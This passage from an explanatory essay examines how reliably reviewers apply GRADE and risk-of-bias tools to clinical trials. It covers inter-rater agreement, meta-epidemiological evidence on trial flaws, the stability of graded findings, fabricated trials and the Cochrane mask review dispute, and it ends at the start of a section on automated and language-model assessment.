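Reviewers can apply these rules correctly to the same data and still reach different grades if they use different thresholds. Hultcrantz and colleagues imagine a drug that prevents 13 strokes per 1,000 people (confidence interval 6 to 20). If the drug is cheap and harmless, a guideline panel might recommend it for as few as 5 strokes prevented per 1,000. The whole interval is above that threshold, so certainty is high. If the drug also causes 5 heart attacks per 1,000, the panel might require it to prevent at least 10 strokes per 1,000. The interval extends below 10, so certainty falls to moderate.

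The choice of threshold can reverse the conclusion. The gel reduced pain by 1.2 points (1.0 to 1.4), and the team concluded that it probably reduces pain. A team with an MID of 1.5 points, which is within the published range, would instead grade the claim that the gel has little or no effect. The whole interval is below 1.5, so there is no imprecision. The missing placebos wouldn't matter much, since they would tend to exaggerate the benefit, which is already below the MID. This team could reasonably report with high certainty that the gel has little or no effect on pain.

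Both statements are correct by GRADE's definitions, but a reader who saw only the conclusions would think the teams had found opposite results. Unless reviewers state their threshold, a second team or a computer program cannot reliably reproduce the grade.

Many outcomes have no established MID, so the threshold can be fairly arbitrary. *Effects of Gait Training with Lower-Limb Robotic Exoskeletons and Exoskeleton-Type Devices*, a review of walking aids for people who have had a stroke, used a main threshold of 0.2 standard deviations and checked its grades against 0.5. The OIS was about 800 people at 0.2 and 128 at 0.5.

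Older grades followed different rules as well. Under the 2011 guidance, systematic reviewers were to start with the OIS and leave decision thresholds to guideline panels. In 2022, Zeng and colleagues made the confidence interval's position relative to a threshold the main test for both groups. A review from 2015 and one from 2025 could therefore grade the same trials differently for imprecision, even if the reviewers agreed about what matters to patients.

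## Do trained assessors agree with each other?

Trained assessors often disagree about both risk of bias and the certainty of evidence. They tend to agree more when they have written shared rules for the review they are working on, though most of the studies showing this are small.

### Agreement on risk of bias

RoB 2's developers hoped that narrow questions would help assessors agree. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* by having four raters each apply the tool to one outcome from each of 70 randomly chosen trials. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.16 for the overall judgement (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24). The raters had agreed in advance on the outcome and the effect of interest for each trial, so they were answering the same questions. But they hadn't practised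 together, according to Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues' early report on the study, *Reliability and applicability of the revised Cochrane 'Risk of bias' tool*.

Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*, then tested whether preparation improves agreement. Four raters assessed 80 results from 16 trials of cannabis-based treatments for multiple sclerosis. In a practice round on five trials, agreement was worse than chance (kappa −0.15). The team wrote instructions for answering each signalling question in this review. The practice round and the writing took about 40 hours. With the instructions, kappa was 0.42 on the other 11 trials, and the average time per trial fell from 168.5 minutes to 41.

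On the five practice trials, however, kappa rose only to 0.11. The 0.42 comes from different trials, which may have been easier to judge, so the instructions may not explain all of the improvement.

Two later studies found better agreement within a team. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, gave three reviewers a week of training. The reviewers' kappa for the overall judgement on 20 trials was 0.57. Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, took one trial from each of 50 published meta-analyses and had three reviewers rate it without seeing the published rating. The reviewers agreed with each other on 70% of the overall judgements, with a weighted kappa of 0.56. Agreement between their consensus and the published ratings was lower,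 at 54% with a kappa of 0.36.

| Domain | Minozzi and colleagues (2020), four raters | Huang and colleagues, three reviewers | Gandhi and colleagues, panel against published ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Deviations from the intended treatment (effect of assignment) | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Missing outcome data | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Measurement of the outcome | 0.22 to 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
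| Selection of the reported result | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| **Overall** | **0.16** | **0.57** | **0.36** |

In all three studies, assessors agreed fairly well on randomisation but poorly on deviations from the intended treatment, the domain that relies on the difficult phrase "trial context".

ROBUST-RCT, the simpler alternative to RoB 2, has had one small test. Vidor, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models*, had three medical students apply its six core items to nine trials. Before the students discussed their answers, Fleiss' kappa was 0.49 (0.30 to 0.68) across the 54 judgements. This is much higher than 0.16, but it pools judgements on separate items instead of measuring agreement on each trial's overall risk, and pooling can raise kappa. For example, two assessors who rated every trial low risk for randomisation and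 high risk for blinding, without reading any of them, would have a perfect pooled kappa of 1.

### Agreement on GRADE ratings

Agreement between assessors using GRADE has varied widely from the start. *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations* reports an early pilot in which 17 judges graded the evidence on 12 questions. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.82 depending on the question.

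*The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013) is the most favourable study. After two training exercises, ten students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group rated the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. Inter-rater reliability for two raters rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. Some of that gain may come from looking at the same evidence a second time.

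These figures are also easy to misread as agreement between two people. They rise to between 0.74 and 0.80 for three raters and between 0.79 and 0.84 for four, which is how the reliability of an *average* of several ratings behaves. The standard formula is:

reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of raters and r is the reliability of one rater. The formula reproduces the published figures almost exactly when r is about 0.49 for the students and 0.56 for the members. A single person's GRADE rating therefore seems only moderately reliable, though far more reliable than an unaided impression, for which the same formula gives 0.16 to 0.18.

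Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, found less agreement in ordinary working conditions. Pairs of experienced reviewers used a slightly modified version of GRADE to make 111 assessments across three large reviews. For the overall grade, kappa was 0.44 in a review of treatments for bronchiolitis, a lung infection in infants, and 0.18 in one of pain relief for hip fractures. In the third, on shoulder surgery, kappa couldn't be calculated because one reviewer gave every outcome the same grade, but the pair agreed 58% of the time.

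The reviewers agreed least about precision, with kappas of 0.18 to 0.21. They struggled to set decision thresholds and optimal information sizes, and many outcomes had no pooled confidence interval because there was no meta-analysis. Later guidance has changed the rules for imprecision, but reviewers still have to choose a threshold. The reviewers also disagreed about what the lowest grade meant. Some thought that even one study justified "low" and kept "very low" for outcomes with no evidence.

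*Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence varies with the complexity* tested an American grading method related to GRADE on two reviews and found that experienced reviewers could reach very different overall grades from the same evidence, especially when it was complex.

In these studies the raters graded the same set of evidence. Separate review teams may also include different studies, pool them differently and choose different thresholds, so their published grades probably agree less. Direct comparisons of published GRADE ratings from overlapping reviews are hard to find.

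### Where the disagreement comes from

Many disagreements arise because the article doesn't report something. In *RoBuster*, Dhrangadhariya (2026) had two experts answer RoB 2's 22 signalling questions for nine physiotherapy trials and highlight the text that supported each answer. In 83% of their disagreements, one expert gave an answer and the other marked "no information".

Assessors also differ in how much they are willing to infer. Huang and colleagues compared their reviewers' judgements with those in Cochrane reviews of the same trials. One Cochrane team assumed that a trial had concealed its assignments, reasoning that its experienced investigator had probably left out the details to save words. Huang's reviewers used only what the main article reported. The two groups also disagreed about trials in which patients knew their treatment and reported symptoms to a blinded interviewer.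 Some Cochrane authors treated the interviewer as the outcome assessor, while Huang's reviewers followed RoB 2's guidance and treated the patient as the assessor.

Questions that ask for a prediction are harder still. In the RoBuster study, kappa (adjusted for uneven use of the labels) was 0.83 for whether the assignment sequence was random, but 0 for whether missing data could depend on the true outcome and for whether knowing the treatment was likely to have influenced measurement. Researchers can report how they generated a random sequence but not what patients would have said about their pain if they hadn't known their treatment. The study's nine trials are too few to make any single figure reliable, and agreement was also poor on some factual questions. The experts had to check the trial registry to judge whether the analysis followed a plan finalised in time, and they agreed on only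 two of the nine trials.

Predictions often depend on knowledge of the disease, and in 2020 Minozzi and colleagues listed poor knowledge of the subject among their raters' main difficulties. Guyatt and colleagues describe a trial that measures deaths, in which doctors know who is getting the new treatment. In heart failure, the lack of blinding is a serious concern because doctors have many other powerful treatments that they might give to one group more than the other. It matters much less in multiple sclerosis, where no such additional treatment has been shown to affect mortality. An assessor who knows neither disease would have trouble telling these cases apart.

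Teams that agree on every item can still disagree about a study's overall risk of bias. The three published reviews that Guyatt and colleagues use as examples required one, two and three high-risk items, respectively, to rate a study at high risk overall. The reviews used different tools on different kinds of study, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the choice of threshold can change a grade. Suppose a meta-analysis has five equally weighted trials with similar results, and the trials have 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 high-risk items.

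| Items needed for "high risk" | Weight of high-risk trials | Decision with a 65% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | Rate down |
| Two | 40% | Don't rate down |
| Three | 20% | Don't rate down |

If nothing else is wrong, the team that requires one item reports moderate certainty and the others report high certainty.

### What detailed instructions change

Dhrangadhariya's team tried to reduce disagreement with 27 "visual placards", flowcharts that show assessors where to look in an article and how to answer each question. One of the disagreements that prompted the placards was about a trial with outcome data for 133 of its 138 participants. Both experts had highlighted the same numbers, but one answered that data were available for nearly all participants and the other answered that they weren't. The placard sets the threshold at 95%, so the answer for this trial, which has data for 96%,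 is now "yes".

Average agreement on which text to highlight was 11% in ten trials assessed without the placards and 28% in a different set of nine trials assessed with them. The largest improvement, from 20% to 91%, had little to do with judging bias, because it followed an instruction to highlight the whole table of patients' characteristics instead of parts of it. Agreement on the text stayed at zero for nine of the 22 questions, including most of those that require a prediction.

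A fixed rule can also make assessors agree on the wrong answer. Suppose a trial has no data on 4% of its participants and only 1% are known to have died. Two assessors who both apply the 95% rule to deaths would agree, but both could miss serious bias from the missing data.

### How often teams depart from the instructions

Review teams often don't follow the tools' instructions. *The application of ROBINS-I guidance in systematic reviews of non-randomised studies* (Iheozor-Ejiofor, Savović and colleagues, 2025) checked 492 reviews from the second half of 2022 against ten criteria, and only one met them all.

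- Five reviews (1%) specified a target trial, and 99 (20%) listed the important confounding factors.
- 63 (13%) used non-standard judgements, most often "high" instead of "serious". One used scores of 1, 2 and 3.
- Of the 476 that reported ROBINS-I results, only 57 (12%) linked them to specific outcomes, although the tool judges one result at a time.

Some of these teams may have done the work without reporting it, so the figures partly reflect poor reporting. In a random sample of 50 of the reviews, none reported how well its assessors agreed.

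RoB 2 has similar problems. Minozzi, Gonzalez-Lorenzo and colleagues found that systematic reviews often adhered poorly to Cochrane's RoB 2 guidance. Moore and other Cochrane editors listed ten common misuses they had seen over 19 months, including not stating which effect the team wanted to estimate. In the invented exercise trial, the choice of effect alone moved one domain from low to high risk.

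### Are transparent reasons enough?

GRADE's supporters can reply that identical grades were never the main aim. *GRADE guidelines 1* (2011) recommends tables that give detailed reasons for each rating, and Guyatt and colleagues ask teams to state and justify their threshold for high risk. A reader who disagrees with a judgement can then change it and work out the new grade. Berkman, Lohr and colleagues suggest in *Reliability Testing of the AHRQ EPC Approach* that some complex decisions may have to stay with the review team because they require subject knowledge.

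This is a good defence when teams differ about values, such as how many prevented strokes justify a drug's side effects. Forcing them to give the same grade would only hide the disagreement. The defence is weaker when one team has misread a trial or misunderstood a question, because a clear explanation doesn't make the grade correct.

The defence also depends on teams publishing their reasons, but among the reviews that reported ROBINS-I results, only 11% justified their judgements and 3% gave their answers to the signalling questions. Assessors who do record their evidence may choose different passages, as the 28% overlap in highlighted text shows. And many readers use only the grade. For a guideline panel, the difference between "moderate" and "low" can decide whether a recommendation is strong or conditional.

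### Published ratings as a standard for software

Gandhi and colleagues' data show how uncertain a single published human rating is, although researchers who test software often treat one as the correct answer. Their panel, the published reviews or both rated 12 of the 50 trials at high risk of bias, but the two agreed on only five of those 12. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the two groups judged different results from the same trial.

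If a program had given exactly the same ratings that the panel of three human reviewers reached by consensus, its accuracy measured against the published ratings would have been 54%.

A program that was always right would also appear to make mistakes. Assume that the panel and the published reviews are each right with probability q, that their errors are independent, and that a wrong rating is equally likely to be either of the other two labels. They would then agree with probability:

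q² + (1 − q)² / 2

Setting this equal to 0.54 gives a q of about 0.70, so a perfect program would score only about 70% against either group. The assumptions are generous, because human errors aren't purely random. The published reviews rated 12% of the trials at high risk, and the panel rated 22% at high risk. If the published reviews were too lenient, an equally lenient program would score better against them than one that found the flaws they missed.

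A fairer test would use several people's independent ratings of the same result and report how well they agreed. Averaging four people's GRADE ratings instead of using one would raise reliability from about 0.5 to about 0.8, according to the formula that fits Mustafa and colleagues' figures. Discussion among raters may help less, since Mustafa and colleagues found that consensus ratings by pairs were no more reliable.

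## Do the flaws and the grades predict which findings are wrong?

Two assessors can agree about a trial and both be wrong, so a more basic test is whether flawed trials give different results from sound ones, and whether highly graded findings hold up better than the rest. Trials with certain flaws, mainly in randomisation and blinding, seem to report exaggerated benefits. Findings graded high tend to hold up when new trials are done, but the three lower grades are hard to distinguish by how often their findings do.

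### Comparing flawed trials with sound ones

Nobody knows the true effect of most treatments, so researchers can't mark trials right or wrong. Instead they use meta-epidemiology, which means collecting many meta-analyses, comparing the trials with and without a flaw inside each one, and averaging the differences. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016), a review of such studies, included only those that compared trials within the same meta-analysis, so that each comparison stayed within one clinical question. Otherwise, if a field ran careless trials of very effective treatments, carelessness would look like the cause of the large effects.

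The result is a ratio of odds ratios:

ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio in flawed trials / odds ratio in sound trials

Researchers code the data so that an odds ratio below 1 means the treatment helped. If dividing the odds ratio from flawed trials by the one from sound trials gives a number below 1, the flawed trials show more benefit. Researchers usually describe a result of 0.87 as a 13% exaggeration. At that level, if the true odds ratio is 0.80, flawed trials will report about 0.70. A treatment that cuts the odds of a bad outcome by 20% will then seem to cut them by about 30%, and a useless treatment will seem to cut them by 13%.

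Two large studies used this method. *Influence of reported study design characteristics on intervention effect estimates* (Savović, Jones and colleagues, 2012) combined seven earlier collections into one, called BRANDO, with 1,973 trials in 234 meta-analyses. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* (Savović, Turner and colleagues, 2017) reported the ROBES study, which covered 2,443 trials in 228 meta-analyses and used the judgements that Cochrane review authors had already made with Cochrane's first risk-of-bias tool.

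| Flaw | BRANDO, all outcomes | BRANDO, subjective outcomes | ROBES, all outcomes | ROBES, subjective outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence not clearly random | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Assignments not clearly concealed | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| No clear blinding | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Missing outcome data | Not studied | Not studied | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Across all outcomes combined, chance is unlikely to explain any of these ratios except the one for missing data, whose interval runs from 0.92 to 1.05.

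Both studies counted a trial as flawed if its article left out the relevant details. In ROBES, reviewers had rated 50% of trials "unclear" for the random sequence and only 3% "high risk". When the researchers grouped the unclear trials with the sound ones, blinding still had a ratio of 0.87 (0.79 to 0.95), but the intervals for the other flaws all included 1, possibly just because so few high-risk trials remained. Still, the ratios for randomisation mostly describe trials that reported it badly, and those trials may have randomised properly.

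The flaws also tend to occur together. In ROBES, trials with a sound random sequence had about ten times the odds of sound allocation concealment. After adjustment for the other flaws, the ratios for sequence and concealment moved to 0.95 and 0.96, with intervals that included 1. The ratio for blinding stayed at 0.88 (0.81 to 0.94).

But in ROBES, lack of blinding went with as much exaggeration for deaths as for subjective outcomes (0.83 for both). Biased scoring can't explain the result for deaths. Unblinded doctors might give one group better care, but it would be a coincidence if that had the same effect. Perhaps researchers who skipped blinding were also careless in other ways that nobody recorded. BRANDO had found bias mainly in subjective outcomes, and Savović's team suspects that ROBES obscured this difference because its judgements came from so many reviewers with varying training.

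### Does blinding matter?

Most earlier studies compared trials described as "double blind" with other trials, though researchers use that phrase to mean different things. In the MetaBLIND study, published as *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) worked out who knew the treatment assignments in 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, and wrote to some of the trialists to ask. The results surprised the researchers.

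| Who was not blinded | Outcome | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Reported by patients | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) |
| Healthcare providers | Decided by providers, such as readmission | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) |
| Outcome assessors | Subjective, scored by an observer | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

They found no evidence that blinding made a difference on average. The first interval is wide enough to include both a large exaggeration and none. The third is narrower and hard to reconcile with the idea that unblinded assessors routinely inflate benefits. The ratio didn't fall for the most subjective outcomes either (1.10, interval 0.75 to 1.63).

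The best evidence on the other side comes from comparisons within single trials, where confounding is not a serious worry. Moustgaard and colleagues cite reviews of 51 trials that measured the outcome both with and without blinding. Unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. In another 12 trials, researchers randomised patients to a blinded or an unblinded part of the study. In those that tested complementary or alternative medicine, lack of blinding exaggerated patient-reported benefits by 0.56 standard deviations. But such trials are rare, and nobody knows how typical they are.

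Moustgaard and colleagues give several reasons their study could have missed a real effect of blinding. Unblinded trials may be more pragmatic, with looser control over treatment and therefore smaller benefits, which would hide any exaggeration caused by the lack of blinding. Reviewers may be more likely to pool blinded and unblinded trials when their results are similar. Some patients in blinded trials will have guessed which treatment they were taking. The team recommends that researchers keep using blinding wherever they can, at least until someone repeats the study.

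Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) surveyed 41 meta-epidemiological studies in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*. Seven of the studies were based on comparisons within trials. The survey rated its findings with GRADE and informed ROBUST-RCT.

| Flaw | Ratio (95% interval) | Certainty that it exaggerates benefit |
|---|---|---|
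| Unblinded assessors, subjective outcomes | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) | High |
| Unblinded patients, patient-reported outcomes | 0.36 (0.28 to 0.48) | Moderate |
| Poor random sequence | 0.94 (0.90 to 0.97) | Moderate |
| Poor concealment | 0.92 (0.88 to 0.97) | Moderate |

Trials stopped early for benefit probably overestimate effects (moderate certainty), but missing data may lead trials to underestimate them (low certainty). The influence of selective reporting and departures from intention-to-treat analysis remains uncertain.

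The startling figure of 0.36 warrants caution. It probably comes from the same small set of trials of complementary medicine, because the standard formula for turning a difference in standard deviations into an odds ratio converts 0.56 standard deviations to 0.36. Unblinded patients in such studies may also be comparing a treatment with nothing, while blinded patients compare it with a placebo. If placebos make people feel better, part of the gap is a real effect and not bias.

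The grades in the survey are open to dispute. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies of blinding. From three that made within-trial comparisons of outcome assessors, they got a ratio of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92). They rated the certainty of this result moderate because the interval crossed 0.90, their threshold for a difference that matters. Wang's survey rated the equivalent result high, although its interval reaches 0.93. The two teams used overlapping evidence but their grades differ by one level, seemingly because of the threshold.

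Blinding may also affect findings about side effects. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* reports a ratio of 0.68 (0.53 to 0.88) for trials with unblinded participants, meaning that those trials found relatively less harm. The estimate comes from only 82 trials. Guyatt and colleagues assumed the opposite effect for the malaria drug primaquine.

The evidence of bias is strongest for unblinded scoring of subjective outcomes, because comparisons within trials support it, although MetaBLIND casts doubt on the usual size of that bias. The evidence against poor randomisation and concealment is consistent but modest. There is almost no such evidence for two of RoB 2's five domains, missing data and selective reporting, but both could still distort results. Missing data can push a result either way, so large errors could still average out to near 1, and a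 hand-picked result may look normal next to the others.

### Adjusting the estimate instead of labelling it

If researchers know roughly how much a flaw distorts results, they could correct for it. Rebecca Turner and colleagues set out a way of doing this in 2009, known as bias-adjusted meta-analysis. Assessors describe the ideal study for the question, list how each real study departs from it, and give a range for how far each departure has probably shifted the result. The analyst then changes both the estimate and its uncertainty (for odds ratios, on a logarithmic scale):

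adjusted estimate = reported estimate − expected bias

adjusted variance = reported variance + variance of the bias

The adjustment shifts each study's estimate to correct for the expected bias and widens its interval to reflect uncertainty about that bias. The adjusted studies then go into an ordinary meta-analysis, which gives less weight to the more uncertain ones.

The numbers can also come from meta-epidemiology instead of opinion. Take a large unblinded trial with a subjective outcome and an odds ratio of 0.60 (0.45 to 0.80). In BRANDO, the average ratio for such trials was 0.78, so the adjusted estimate is 0.60 / 0.78, or 0.77. The bias also varied, with a standard deviation of 0.37 between trials in the same meta-analysis and 0.23 between meta-analyses:

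variance of the bias = 0.37² + 0.23² ≈ 0.19

The trial's own variance is about 0.02, but the total is nearly ten times larger, which widens the interval to 0.31–1.89. Adding patients would hardly narrow it, because even an infinitely large trial would have an interval from less than half its estimate to more than double it.

In a GRADE table, reviewers would instead typically report the same trial's result as 0.60 (0.45 to 0.80), rate the evidence down one level for risk of bias and write that the treatment "probably" helps. The reader would have to guess how much to discount the 0.60.

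Adjustment also keeps more evidence than excluding flawed trials. Savović and colleagues calculated that giving less weight to trials with a poor or unclear random sequence would typically raise the variance of the pooled result by 13%. Excluding those trials would raise it by 217%, because only about a quarter of trials had a clearly adequate sequence.

The adjusted result is only as reliable as the estimates of bias used to calculate it. If MetaBLIND is right that the average bias from unblinded assessors is close to zero, shifting 0.60 to 0.77 adds an error instead of removing one. Using assessors' opinions to set the numbers brings back the disagreements seen with risk-of-bias tools, though others can at least change those numbers. Some of GRADE's concerns, such as the suspicion that a company has withheld a trial's results, are hard to quantify. Widening the interval seems easier to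 defend than shifting the estimate, because both of Savović's studies found that bias in unblinded trials with subjective outcomes is unpredictable.

### Do higher grades hold up better?

Fewer studies have tested the grades. The best-designed one, *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015), tested whether graders could predict which estimates would remain stable as new studies were published. It used a version of GRADE from the American Evidence-based Practice Centers, which calls the lowest grade "insufficient".

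Gartlehner and colleagues started with 37 Cochrane reports whose evidence had ended up graded high. From these they prepared 160 documents, each containing only the evidence that had appeared by an earlier date. Graders rated these partial versions, and the researchers checked whether each early estimate matched the final one. They treated the final estimate as a stand-in for the truth because it had a high grade.

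In a survey, 208 people who produce or use reviews predicted that at least 86% of high-graded estimates would stay stable, and at most 33% of those graded insufficient. On the strictest definition of stability, the actual figures were 71% and 54%. Only moderate grades performed as expected on all three definitions.

The grades had a C index between 0.56 and 0.58. The C index is roughly the chance that an estimate that stayed stable has a higher grade than one that didn't, so a score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

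This result is weaker evidence against GRADE than it appears. Graders gave only 17 of the 160 documents a high rating, so the gap between 71% and 86% amounts to about three estimates. More importantly, every body of evidence in the study eventually reached a high grade. Early findings that were later overturned, or were never tested in enough good trials, had little chance of being included. A low grade would have been a useful warning in those cases, so excluding them probably made low grades look too pessimistic. Gartlehner and colleagues nevertheless concluded that many low or insufficient grades were too strict.

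Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues avoided that problem in *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* by following 150 Cochrane reviews of all grades that were updated with new data between 2016 and 2021.

| Original grade | Reviews | Same direction and statistical significance after the update |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

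High-certainty estimates typically changed by a factor of 1.06. Estimates with lower grades typically changed by factors of 1.12 to 1.33, with no clear order among the grades. In this sample, moderate-certainty findings were no more stable than very low-certainty ones. The number of GRADE domains with a problem predicted changes slightly better. When no domain had a problem, 93% of findings were unchanged, compared with 75% for one, 68% for two and 62% for three.

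Part of this pattern arises because an updated meta-analysis still contains the old trials. For high-certainty evidence, the typical standard error fell to 0.87 of its old value, which implies that about three quarters of the information (0.87²) in the new estimate was already in the old one, so the estimate was unlikely to change much. Weak evidence can also easily pass the test of "same statistical significance", because a result with a very wide confidence interval can stay non-significant for years without anyone learning whether the treatment works.

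Grades change fairly often when reviews are updated. In a sample of 151 updated Cochrane reviews, the grade stayed the same in 103, fell in 28 and rose in 20, reaching high in only six. More research doesn't reliably increase certainty, perhaps because new trials often have the same faults as the old ones.

All these studies are limited because a stable estimate can still be wrong. If every trial of a painkiller is unblinded, the next unblinded trial will probably agree with them. Researchers who test grades by checking whether estimates stay stable can catch errors due to chance, but they will miss any bias that the old and new trials share.

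### Objections to ranking evidence by method

Some philosophers of science think the whole approach is mistaken. Jacob Stegenga argues that no ranking of methods can be right, because how strongly a study supports a claim depends on many things, including its size, conduct and relevance, and what is known about how the treatment works. People can reasonably weigh these in many ways and get different answers. He sees the poor agreement between assessors, and between different quality tools, as a symptom of this.

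GRADE isn't a fixed ranking, because evidence from trials can be rated down to very low and evidence from observational studies can be rated up. This answers the crudest version of the objection, but the starting grades still depend on the method, and no theory explains why a serious problem in any domain should lower the grade by exactly one level. Djulbegovic's data give GRADE some practical support, because evidence with no serious problems held up better, whether or not the finer steps are justified.

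Nancy Cartwright objects that even a perfect trial shows only that a treatment worked for the people in it. Whether it will work elsewhere depends on whether the other things it needs are in place, and the trial can't show what those are. In one of her examples, a randomised trial in Tennessee found that children learned more in smaller classes, so California cut class sizes statewide in the 1990s. But it had too few qualified teachers and classrooms, and the results were disappointing.

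GRADE deals with this under indirectness. Reviewers using Core GRADE assume that relative effects carry over to new settings unless there is a good reason to doubt it, while Cartwright wants positive reasons to think that they do. GRADE's assumption seems fair for most drugs, since human bodies resemble each other far more than school systems do, but it is much riskier for social programmes and public health.

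Under the definition from Hultcrantz and colleagues, a grade accompanies a claim about where the true effect lies, and that claim can turn out to be false. But GRADE attaches no probability to the claim, so nobody can say how many "moderate" findings would have to fail before the label was misleading. The percentages in Gartlehner's study came from its 208 respondents, not from GRADE. A forecaster's "70%" predictions can be checked against how often they come true, but checking a reviewer's "moderate" ratings this way would require a number that the reviewer never agreed to.

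### Fabricated trials

Risk-of-bias tools are built on the assumption that the trial happened. Someone who invents a trial can also invent a computer-generated randomization sequence, sealed envelopes, blinded assessors and a low dropout rate, and an assessor who applies RoB 2 correctly will rate the result at low risk of bias. If the invented sample is large, the fake result also gets more weight in a meta-analysis and narrows the pooled confidence interval.

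The anaesthetist John Carlisle examined 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between 2017 and 2020 and judged that 73 (14%) contained false data. These included 67 of the 153 trials (44%) for which he had a spreadsheet of individual patient data, and 6 of the 373 (2%) for which he didn't. The 44% is not a fair estimate for trials in general, partly because the journal sometimes asked for spreadsheets when it was already suspicious. But the gap suggests that someone who has only the article would miss most fabrication.

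During the pandemic, several meta-analyses found that the antiparasitic drug ivermectin greatly reduced deaths from covid-19. One of the most influential trials was reported in an Egyptian preprint. The preprint server withdrew it in July 2021 after a student, Jack Lawrence, found copied text and data that listed some patients as dying before the study began.

INSPECT-SR, a tool developed by Jack Wilkinson and colleagues, helps reviewers decide whether they trust a trial enough to include it. Reviewers look for retractions and published expressions of concern, check the trial's registration and ethical approval, and judge whether its text, figures and numbers are plausible. For instance, a trial might report recruiting hundreds of patients with a rare disease at one hospital in a few weeks, or an average that whole-number scores from the stated number of people could not produce.

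This is a separate judgement from risk of bias, and it should come first, because the quality of a trial's blinding is irrelevant if the patients were invented. It can miss fabricated data if the forger was careful to avoid impossible numbers, and it may raise suspicion about honest researchers who reported such numbers by mistake.

### When readers take uncertainty for proof of no effect

A reasonable grade can also mislead readers who take "we can't tell" to mean "it doesn't work". A well-known recent example is Cochrane's review of physical measures against respiratory viruses, which Tom Jefferson and colleagues updated in January 2023. For medical masks compared with no masks in the community, the risk ratio for laboratory-confirmed flu or covid-19 was 1.01, with a confidence interval from 0.72 to 1.42. Jefferson's team graded this evidence as moderate certainty and wrote that masks probably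 make little or no difference, but warned that the risk of bias in the trials and people's poor adherence made it hard to draw firm conclusions.

The warning got lost in public discussion of the review. Jefferson told an interviewer, "There is just no evidence that they make any difference." A *New York Times* column about the review was headlined "The Mask Mandates Did Nothing". In March, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, said it was "inaccurate and misleading" to claim the review showed that masks don't work. She said the review had looked at whether *promoting* masks slows the spread of viruses, and that the results were inconclusive.

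Critics of the "masks don't work" reading made two good points. First, an interval from 0.72 to 1.42 is compatible with masks preventing more than a quarter of infections. Second, the trials measured the effect of being assigned to wear a mask, and many people assigned to masks didn't wear them. In a Danish trial, fewer than half said they had worn the mask as instructed. In a large trial in Bangladesh, promotion raised mask-wearing from about 13% to only 42%.

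The review's defenders had good points too. A government can recommend or require masks but can't make people wear them properly, so policymakers need to know the effect of promoting masks. Laboratory studies show that masks block particles, but not that a mask policy prevents illness. Observational studies of masks are heavily confounded, because people who wear them tend to be careful in other ways. Defenders also objected that Cochrane's leadership was distancing itself, under public pressure, from a review that had passed Cochrane's own editorial process.

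A stricter grade could have helped both sides. Core GRADE usually rates evidence down two levels when the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, as this one does. The finding would then have been graded low or worse, with wording such as "masks may make little or no difference, but the evidence is uncertain". That would have been harder to turn into a headline saying that masks don't work, though it wouldn't have vindicated anyone who said the trials proved that they do.

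## How well do automated systems judge risk of bias?

Language models can judge a trial's risk of bias in a couple of minutes. In tests using RoB 2, their overall judgements usually match published human judgements for 40% to 60% of trials. Human teams working separately don't agree with each other much more often. Matching the published label is a weak test, because a model can reach the right label without following RoB 2's rules.

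### RobotReviewer

Automated risk-of-bias assessment began well before chatbots. Iain Marshall, Joël Kuiper and Byron Wallace published RobotReviewer in 2016, having trained it on 12,808 trial reports that Cochrane reviewers had assessed with the original risk-of-bias tool. The reviewers had often quoted the passage behind a judgement, so the developers could match quotations to reports and get thousands of labelled examples without hiring annotators. For each domain it covered, RobotReviewer classified trials as low risk or not, and showed the user the sentences that supported its answer. It agreed with Cochrane judgements 71% of the time, while two Cochrane reviews of the same trial agreed 78% of the time. Its main limitation was that it could only do the task it was trained on. Adapting it to RoB 2 would have required thousands of new examples that didn't yet exist.

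### Tests of language models

A large language model does not need examples of this kind. A researcher gives it the text of the trial and written instructions, known as a prompt, for judging the risk of bias.

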